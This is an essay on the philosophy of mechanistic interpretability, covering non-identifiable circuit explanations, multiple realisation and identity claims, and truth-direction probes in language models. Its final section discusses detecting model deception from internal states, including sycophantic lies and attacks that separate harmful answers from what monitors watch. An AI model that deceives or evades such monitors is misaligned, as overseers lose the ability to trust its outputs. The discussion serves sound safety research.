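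GPT-2 small provides more evidence, because its layers are separate components with their own inputs and outputs. Copying the activations of the whole feed-forward layer from a prompt with the names reversed does nothing to reverse the answer. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that the layer still carries the order of the names along two directions that cancel, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate. The learned direction can therefore be used to control the model's answer, but it is poor evidence that the layer implements a variable for the order of the names.

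## Does the evidence single out one mechanistic explanation?

Two research teams could give conflicting explanations of how the same network performs the same task, and both explanations could pass every test the teams know how to run. The network may still contain only one mechanism, so this need not be a case of multiple realisation.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would settle its value. Suppose a machine multiplies its input by a and then by b, and we can see only the input and the output. If the output is always six times the input, we know that ab = 6, but a = 2 with b = 3 fits as well as a = 1 with b = 6, and we can't rule out either with more data of this kind. So the product is identifiable, but the two factors are not unless we can open the machine and read the number between the two steps.

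Identifiability therefore depends on what we can do to a system. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Hypotheses that we can't tell apart with the available evidence form an equivalence class, like all the pairs of numbers whose product is six.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. It defines an explanation as an algorithm and a claim about where in the network that algorithm runs. Explanations are identifiable under a set of criteria if only one explanation can meet those criteria. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but contain different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse explanation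 and a detailed explanation of the same network are therefore not incompatible.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The study used networks small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. Its main example is a network that computes the "exclusive or" function with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers searched for explanations in two orders, both common in interpretability research.

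In the circuit-first approach, they listed every sub-network, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading sets a cut-off for every neuron, and the neuron counts as 1 if its activation is above the cut-off and as 0 if it is below. The reading is consistent if applying the gates to the zeros and ones in each layer gives those in the next layer.

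The algorithm-first method started from a formula, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A mapping from these values to neurons passed only if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas but found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

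### Two readings of one circuit

The study also lists results for another network of the same design, which has 59 perfect circuits. One of these circuits has 24 consistent readings, two of which disagree about a pair of neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q.

Both neurons are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. The cut-off for counting a neuron as 1 can therefore go in two places. With a low cut-off, the neuron counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1, so it means "not both". With a high cut-off, it means "neither". Reading A uses a low cut-off for P and a high one for Q, and reading B does the reverse.

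| Inputs | Reading A: P is "not both", Q is "neither" | Reading B: P is "neither", Q is "not both" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | P = 1, Q = 1 | P = 1, Q = 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 0 | 0 |

Both readings describe the same algorithm, which outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. They conflict on which neuron holds which piece of information.

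The two readings also make different predictions. Suppose we run the circuit on inputs 1 and 0, but replace P's activation with its value on inputs 0 and 0. Under reading A, P still counts as 1, so the answer should stay at 1. Under reading B, P changes from 0 to 1, so "neither" becomes true and the answer should change to 0. Both readings pass the circuit-first test because that test doesn't include this swap.

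The algorithm-first search does make such swaps. It tried 56 formulas on this network and found 12 perfect mappings, which involved four of the formulas. In all 12, Q holds the information about whether both inputs are 1. That agrees with reading B and counts against reading A, though the comparison is indirect because the researchers made the swaps in the whole network but read the gates from a circuit running alone. The swaps didn't settle whether P or a third neuron holds the information about whether neither input is 1.

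The explanations differ less than the raw counts suggest. The circuit's 24 readings use only six sets of cut-offs. Readings with the same cut-offs give every neuron the same zeros and ones on every input, and differ only in what the gates would do with combinations that no input produces. Adding a single harmless connection to a circuit also makes it count as a new one. But readings A and B do conflict, so a more careful count would not remove the problem.

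### What happens in larger networks?

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

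Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and showed no clear change after that. The researchers had expected that a network with more tasks would use its neurons more efficiently. Language models have far more components than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so we can't simply extrapolate from either trend.

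The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and one output. They searched only the part from the first three-neuron layer onwards and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit that works for the earlier part can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least that many. The part they searched was no bigger than the toy networks, so the result shows that a small part stays ambiguous inside a larger network, but not how ambiguous the larger layers are.

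### Two circuits for John and Mary

A single pair of rival circuits is enough to show that the usual criteria don't pick out one. This matters because nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its heads and feed-forward layers, and every subset is a candidate. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for a rival pair in GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task. They gave each connection a trainable on-off switch and searched for a small set that does the task with every other connection set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

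The search produced one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two sets, but each set gives the right answer every time. The team also found a set of just three connections that does the task, and could still find other good sets after excluding any one of the three.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become active only after an ablation. One of their results makes this doubtful. When they switched off only the first set of connections, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still on. If the second set were an independent route in the intact model, we would expect the model to keep doing the task, unless the 96 connections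 the two sets share are crucial. The second set may work only when most of the network is switched off.

Choosing among 32,500 switches is also a kind of training, and it could assemble a mechanism that the intact model never uses. Running the same search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 would help show how much of the success comes from the search. In any case, the ability to do a task in isolation doesn't single out one circuit.

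### How much do discovered circuits vary?

Most automated methods are faster. They estimate how much each component or connection matters on many prompts, combine the estimates, and keep those that rank highest. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two of these methods on six tasks and five models.

For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and feed-forward layers shared an average of only 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit. One method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied between prompts. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons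 in one prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts.

The circuit a method finds also depends on the prompts used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled each task's prompts 100 times with replacement. Circuits from different resamples had an average overlap of 0.561 across three tasks and three models. Some of this variation comes from the network rather than the method. In GPT-2 small, even when measured exactly, the effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With approximate methods, the standard deviation exceeded the mean.

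Méloux and colleagues, who also worked on the "exclusive or" study, distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Even unlimited data would not resolve non-identifiability, while instability may come from small samples or crude approximations that researchers could improve. Many of the unstable circuits also reproduced the model poorly. On the John-and-Mary task in one Llama model, circuits found with different settings disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. If two circuits both fail to reproduce the model, their disagreement is not evidence that the model has two good explanations.

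Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, corrected a flaw in a popular method, one of the two that Li and Subramani compared. The method moves from one prompt to another in small steps. It averages the output's sensitivity to a connection over the steps, then multiplies this average by the total change in the connection's value. Suppose there are two steps:

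| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output's sensitivity to the connection | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the connection's value | 0 | 1 |

The old score multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change, giving 2 × 1 = 2, although the connection changed only when the output was insensitive to it. The new score multiplies sensitivity by change within each step and adds the products, giving 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with the new score as with the old one, and often more.

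Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits found in GPT-2 small for subject-verb agreement. The phrasings fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, so the effect probably depends on the tasks and phrasings.

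*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested how well circuits for one variant of a task work on other variants. In seven of 136 pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. If a model really uses different mechanisms for different phrasings, this variation reflects context dependence, not a failure to identify the mechanism. Each phrasing could still have a single correct explanation, but a circuit averaged over all phrasings might not describe the model's behaviour on any of them.

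### Do we need a unique explanation?

Pragmatists reply that explanations only have to help us predict and control a network. Readings A and B both predict every answer the circuit gives, so someone who cares only about the answers can use either. Neel Nanda and colleagues take a pragmatic approach to interpretability research in general, and propose judging it by measurable tasks chosen so that success would bring researchers closer to their ultimate goal.

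Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail on the goal. For example, someone who plans to edit neuron P has to know which reading is right, and they can't learn that from the circuit's ordinary answers. But we don't need a unique explanation if the remaining candidates agree about what we want to know. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses require different degrees of identification. Finding the group of directions that represents a concept may be enough to steer a model towards it, but editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual variable.

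Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist alternative, the Explanatory View Hypothesis. They hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the ur-explanation if it closely predicts the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs.

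The argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and the activations respond to interventions as representations should, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

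Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow. The argument is a reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly right, not that only one can succeed. They could answer that readings A and B are not faithful enough, because they reduce activations with three levels to zeros and ones. A more faithful description is that P and Q both track roughly how many inputs are 1, which removes the conflict. But the most faithful description is a complete record of the network's arithmetic, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as a trivial explanation. They accept that the right level of precision depends on what people want from an explanation, so any uniqueness would be relative to that choice.

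Stricter causal tests are another option. In the small network, requiring explanations to hold up under swaps counted against reading A. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also suggests accounting for all of a network's internal states and giving causal reasons for leaving components out. In its experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Swap tests are limited too, because almost any algorithm can pass them if the alignment map is unrestricted.

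### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask for something more modest. Economists who claim that one thing causes another routinely state the assumptions under which their data support the claim. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
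2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions it needs.
4. Test each core assumption, or state what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The slogan "Validation is not identification" means that evidence supporting one explanation may not rule out others. For example, if a circuit scores highly for reproducing a model's behaviour, another circuit might score just as highly.

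Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure of success as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, which could not contain one. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as stating an assumption.

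In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. The study relied on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use more loosely.

For the John-and-Mary circuit, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task, patching does not activate other pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. They record no test of these assumptions in the original paper. But Wang and colleagues tested something close to the first when they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and found large gaps between the two. Stating that assumption would have made clear that the result supports calling the 26 heads a circuit for the task, but does not yet show that they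 include every pathway the model uses.

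## What identities between network parts and higher-level kinds can interpretability support?

Some explanations of a network mention things that belong to another theory, such as a task, a belief or a lie. Researchers may then say that part of the network *is* one of these things, for example that a direction in activation space is a model's representation of truth. This can be a strong claim. Chemists who say that water is H2O mean that everyday language and chemistry describe one substance in different terms, not that two substances always occur together. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic identity, and temperature in a gas is a standard example.

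### Temperature and molecular motion

The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that a theory reduces to a more basic one if we can derive its laws from those of the basic one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains, the two theories often use different terms, so the derivation needs bridge principles to connect those terms.

The ideal gas law, for example, belongs to the theory of heat:

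PV = NkT

P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero, and k a constant. Mechanics has no term for temperature. It treats the gas as molecules of mass m bouncing around in a box, which we can take to be a cube with sides of length L. A molecule moving towards a wall at speed u hits it once every 2L/u seconds, and each collision changes its momentum by 2mu, so it exerts an average force of mu²/L. To get the pressure, we add up the forces from all the molecules and divide by the wall's area, L². On average, motion in each of the three directions contributes a third of a molecule's squared speed, so the result is

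PV = ⅔NE

where E is the average kinetic energy of the molecules' motion through the box. The bridge principle is E = (3/2)kT, and substituting it gives PV = NkT.

We chose the bridge principle that makes the derivation work, but that alone doesn't justify it. Nagel also required bridge principles to be well established and not arbitrary. This one has independent support. For example, it implies that warming one mole of helium by one degree at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules, which agrees with measurements.

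The philosopher Paul Needham disputes even this case. He argues that the more basic theory, properly stated, must include every condition the derivation needs, and that gas temperature then does not reduce to average kinetic energy. The bridge principle holds only for a gas in equilibrium, for instance, and the laws of motion alone don't guarantee equilibrium.

### What identity adds

The derivation would work equally well if temperature and kinetic energy were separate things that always varied together. Claiming that they are identical goes further. Identity is also symmetric, unlike causation, which runs from cause to effect, and realisation, in which a mechanism realises a function but not the reverse. A different mechanism might also have realised the same function.

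Identity is symmetric, so if temperature in a gas is average kinetic energy, then average kinetic energy is temperature. Whatever is true of one is also true of the other, a principle philosophers call the indiscernibility of identicals.

A single difference between two things is enough to show that they are not identical. For example, name copying in general can't be the activity of the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, because when an experimenter ablates those heads, their activity stops but the copying mostly continues as backup heads take over. The three heads' activity could still be the copying that takes place on a particular prompt with nothing ablated.

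A type identity concerns a whole kind, such as name copying, while a token identity concerns one occurrence of that kind. The string "1 1 2" illustrates the distinction between types and tokens: it contains two types of numeral but three tokens, because "1" occurs twice.

### Money, jade and temperature

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used the same distinction to argue that most sciences won't reduce to physics in Nagel's way. One of his examples is Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signatures on cheques. A bridge principle would need a physical kind that covers every possible payment and nothing else. Fodor thought finding one would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". Each payment can be identical with some physical event without payment in general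 being identical with a physical kind.

We could list all the realisers and join them with "or". Fodor answered that such a list is not a kind that laws are about. For example, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but it isn't a further law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

Differences between realisers also explain why higher-level laws have exceptions. The economic law fails when a realiser doesn't produce the usual result, even though no physical law has failed. Similarly, "this network adds modulo 59" can be true with exceptions that only the mechanism explains, such as a pizza network's errors on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other.

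In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) accepted that mental states have many realisers but concluded, contrary to Fodor, that psychology would then be a collection of separate theories, not a single independent science. He compared pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learned that every piece was jadeite. We would have no evidence about the colour of nephrite, so "jade is green" would not be well confirmed. Similarly, if pain has equally different realisers in humans and Martians, findings about human pain give us little reason to expect the same in Martians.

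In GPT-2 small, "repeated-name detector" may be a category like jade, which covers two different minerals. The model's duplicate-token heads and induction heads both detect the repeated name, but only the induction heads depend on an earlier head. A researcher who had studied only the induction heads might conclude that disabling the earlier head disables repeated-name detectors, but this would not be true of the duplicate-token heads.

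Kim's remedy was to reduce psychology locally. A local bridge principle has the form:

if a system has structure S, it is in mental state M exactly when it is in physical state P

Human pain could then be one neural state and reptile pain another. David Lewis had made a similar point in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a lottery that has only one winning number each week, which can be 03 one week and 61 another.

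Brains can differ between individuals too, and one brain can change over time. Kim replied that S can be as narrow as necessary, although it might then cover too few cases for anyone to find worth studying. Ned Block objected that local reductions don't tell us what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Kim answered that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that a functionalist can't offer anything more. "Pain" might be a useful concept without picking out a single kind in nature.

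Temperature is the standard example of a successful reduction, but it is also multiply realised, so it must be identified with different physical properties in different kinds of system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, temperature is average molecular kinetic energy in a gas, but average *maximal* kinetic energy in a solid, where molecules can only vibrate in place. It is something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature, although it contains no molecules.

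Unlike findings about jade, findings about temperature in one medium carry over to others. For example, heat flows from a hot gas to a cold solid just as it flows from a hot gas to a cold one. Physicists can explain this with a more general definition of temperature, based on how the number of possible microscopic arrangements grows with energy. A kind with different realisers could be more like jade or more like temperature, so we have to test whether what we learn from one realiser is true of the next.

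### Identities as working hypotheses

Another problem for identity claims, which Kim raised in 1966, is that any observation that fits an identity also fits a perfect correlation, so no experiment could confirm one and refute the other. McCauley and Bechtel (2001), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Heuristic Identity Theory*, accept this but deny that it makes identities useless. In their view, scientists assume identities at the beginning of their research rather than reaching them at the end, because if two descriptions are of one thing, whatever we learn under one should apply under the other. Where the descriptions don't yet match, researchers know what to investigate. An identity also explains the correlation, which would otherwise still need an explanation.

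Their main example is vision. Nineteenth-century researchers disagreed about whether the brain's visual centre was the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, or an area called the angular gyrus. If it is the occipital lobe, the layout of the visual field should correspond to something in the lobe. New bullets in the Russo-Japanese War left some soldiers blind in only part of their visual field. The physician Tatsuji Inouye compared their injuries to map the field onto the lobe. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells there respond to bars of light at particular angles, which is only a small part of seeing. Researchers replaced the single identity between the visual centre and the lobe with more specific ones, such as the identity between activity in the area V4 and the processing of wavelength.

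McCauley and Bechtel call this view heuristic identity theory. It explains why identities are useful, but the same history shows that a useful identity can be false. Researchers first identified the visual centre with one area, which led to better theories even though the centre was not just that area. An identity deserves more confidence when it keeps leading to successful predictions that a mere correlation would not have suggested.

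*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that multiple realisation doesn't justify psychologists in ignoring the brain, even if the brain is only one of many possible realisers of the mind. (This is not the McGrath who studied the Hydra effect.) The paper separates a claim about what exists, that psychological kinds are not identical with kinds of brain state, from a claim about how to do research, that psychologists can learn nothing from brains. Even if the first claim is true, the second doesn't follow.

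McGrath and Russin illustrate this with chess. People can play it with wooden pieces, coconuts in the sand or a computer, so shape isn't what makes a piece a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing from the pieces' shapes. But psychologists are like someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game, who could notice that all the pieces in the front row look alike and guess that they move alike.

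The same reasoning counts against Bechtel and Mundale, who argued that neuroscience has helped psychology and that mental states therefore don't have many realisers. If studying one realiser can be informative even when there are others, the usefulness of studying it doesn't show that there is only one. Similarly, in interpretability, a mechanism found in GPT-2 small can suggest what to look for in another model without being identical to the mechanism there.

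### A ladder of claims

We can order claims about a network by how much they commit us to. In the table, K is a higher-level kind, such as a task or a lie, and P is a state or activity inside the network.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | P accompanies K on the inputs studied | P predicts K on new inputs of the same sort |
| Causal contribution | P helps to produce K's effects | Changing P changes those effects, while control changes of the same size do not |
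| Realisation within a stated domain | P does the job that defines K in that domain | A definition of the job, and tests of P's causes and effects in new contexts within the domain |
| Token identity | This occurrence of K is this occurrence of P | In a single run, P has the timing, causes and effects of K, and no other part does some of K's work |
| Type identity within one network | K and P are the same thing throughout this network | Searches for K without P and for P without K, including after ablations |
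| Type identity across a family | K and P are the same thing in every network of a stated family | A way to recognise P without first looking for K, and tests on networks that played no part in defining P |

Causal abstraction belongs mainly to the third step. It can show that, for the inputs and interventions tested, certain internal values play the role that an algorithm assigns to a variable. It doesn't rule out other values that could play the same role.

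A claim at one step need not include all the earlier ones. A token identity might hold on one prompt but be little evidence about the next. The hardest step is usually from token to type identity, because a single alternative realiser blocks it. The identity claim for name copying in GPT-2 small fails at this step because backup heads can also copy names.

We could preserve the identity by defining P as "the activity of whichever heads are copying names". But then we could recognise P only by looking for name copying, and the identity would be true by definition. McGrath and Russin describe the same problem for brains. If we call anything that performs a certain function a "prefrontal cortex", even in a silicon chip, we can identify the function with activity in the prefrontal cortex. But then the prefrontal cortex itself has many realisers, so multiple realisability remains.

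### Induction heads and task states

The claim that head 5.5 of GPT-2 small is an induction head puts the head in a category, just as "Rex is a dog" puts Rex in one. It is not an identity, so we can't reverse it to say that any induction head is head 5.5. A head that passes the standard test on repeated random tokens realises induction on such inputs, even if it has another role elsewhere, as the two induction heads in the John-and-Mary circuit do.

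We might also identify one occurrence of induction on a single sequence with what the head does there. But head 5.1 does something similar on longer matches, so that occurrence may involve both heads. A type identity between induction and any particular head is even less plausible, because copies of one network can learn induction with different heads.

The two-head mechanism behind induction is a better candidate for type identity. If induction in transformers is this mechanism, disabling the earlier head should always stop induction. But the standard test measures only behaviour, so a head that passes it may not use the mechanism. The identity is therefore a good working hypothesis for transformers in general and is much better established in small ones.

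Function vectors are sometimes treated as a model's task state, the internal state that makes it, for example, translate words or give their opposites. They clearly reach the second step, because adding one can make a model perform a task without any examples. Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment on switching between two instructions supports realisation within a narrow domain.

There are two problems with fully identifying a function vector with a task state. First, the vector is a sum of averages over many prompts, and an average need not occur in any single run. The vector can therefore estimate or replace the state on a particular prompt, but it isn't that state. Second, a single task state should stay the same when only the presentation of the task changes, but function vectors can change with the question format, and the heads involved can change when written instructions replace examples.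 There may be several task states, each tied to a format, or a common state that function vectors capture only partly.

### Is there a direction for truth?

Since 2023, several studies have found that a simple probe can separate true from false statements using a single direction in a model's activations. To call this direction the model's representation of truth, we would need to know that it works for more than one kind of statement and that it reflects what the model takes to be true. If the model confidently accepts a false statement, the direction should indicate "true". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned the assumption that every language model has such a direction.

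Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: truths by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true or honest example above a randomly chosen false or dishonest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four.

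The probes failed on two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55. For the sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's preferred answer as a lie. This assumes that the model still believed its original answer. It may instead have taken the expert's opinion as evidence, in which case a good truth probe should not have flagged the new answer as a lie.

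The other test is less open to this objection. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score 1. A score near 0.55 means the probes tracked neither very well. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) also found, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, that even simple instructions to judge correctness change truth directions and how well they generalise. In their tests, these directions appeared in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning.

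A probe trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets together did well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one dataset can miss it. But a probe that combines unrelated directions could do equally well. Suppose a model marks factual claims as +1 if true and −1 if false on one axis, and marks ethical judgements the same way on another. A probe for either axis alone would fail on the other domain, but a probe that adds the two axes would classify both perfectly, even though the model has no common representation of truth. To distinguish these cases, we need to test the combined probe on a domain it wasn't trained on.

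Comparing the probes' directions geometrically is also harder than it looks. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they appear almost opposed. But if the activations vary a hundred times less along the second axis than along the first (a variance of 0.01 instead of 1), that axis hardly affects the scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary:

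similarity = (1 × 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.01 × (−3)) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.91/1.09 = 0.83

The two probes would rank most statements in a similar order. The weighted similarity between probes predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to another dataset (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary measure). This high R² is less surprising than it seems, because the weighted similarity is essentially the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes already classifies that data well.

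The causal evidence is weaker for general truth directions than for domain-specific ones. After removing the most general directions, Ying and colleagues found others that predicted truth in one domain but were close to chance elsewhere. Pushing the model's activations along the domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. They suggest that the model may encode the general direction without using it to produce truthful answers.

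The general direction is at the first step of the ladder across several domains, and some specific directions reach the second step within their own domains. Neither result supports the claim that one direction *is* the model's representation of truth, and studying more models would not be enough to change this. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined 14 models from six families, using an axis computed from the differences between matched true and false statements. Finding such an axis in every model would show that the correlation is widespread, but not that the axis is a representation of truth. The study ends with a pre-registered prediction about an important further case, statements whose truth a model has to compute instead of recall.

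### What a deception detector would need

A deception detector that reads a model's internal state doesn't always need that state to be identical to deception. If the detector is used to choose which replies a person should check, a reliable correlation in the domain where it is used may be enough. The correlation has to be very reliable, though, because deception may be rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and the detector flags 90% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 90 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the replies it flags are deceptive.

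Using the absence of a detection as evidence of honesty requires a much stronger assumption, that every deceptive reply involves the state the detector tracks. This is half of a local bridge principle in Kim's form. Multiple realisation directly threatens the assumption, since the detector would miss any kind of deception with a different realiser. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy results show how this might happen, if those answers really were lies. A truth direction would also miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements, because deception does not require saying anything false.

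Whether a state is identical to deception matters most when an attacker or further training works against the detector. Either could remove a state that merely accompanies deception and leave the deception in place, which would be impossible if the state were the deception itself. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attacks could separate harmful answers from the internal values that monitors watched, so the two were not identical. To claim an identity for deception, researchers would have to search for deception without the proposed state, both with adversarial prompts and after ablating that state.

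The claim also has to specify which version of the model it covers. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. A company that monitors a single model doesn't need an identity that holds across a model family, but it needs to retest its detector whenever further training changes that model.
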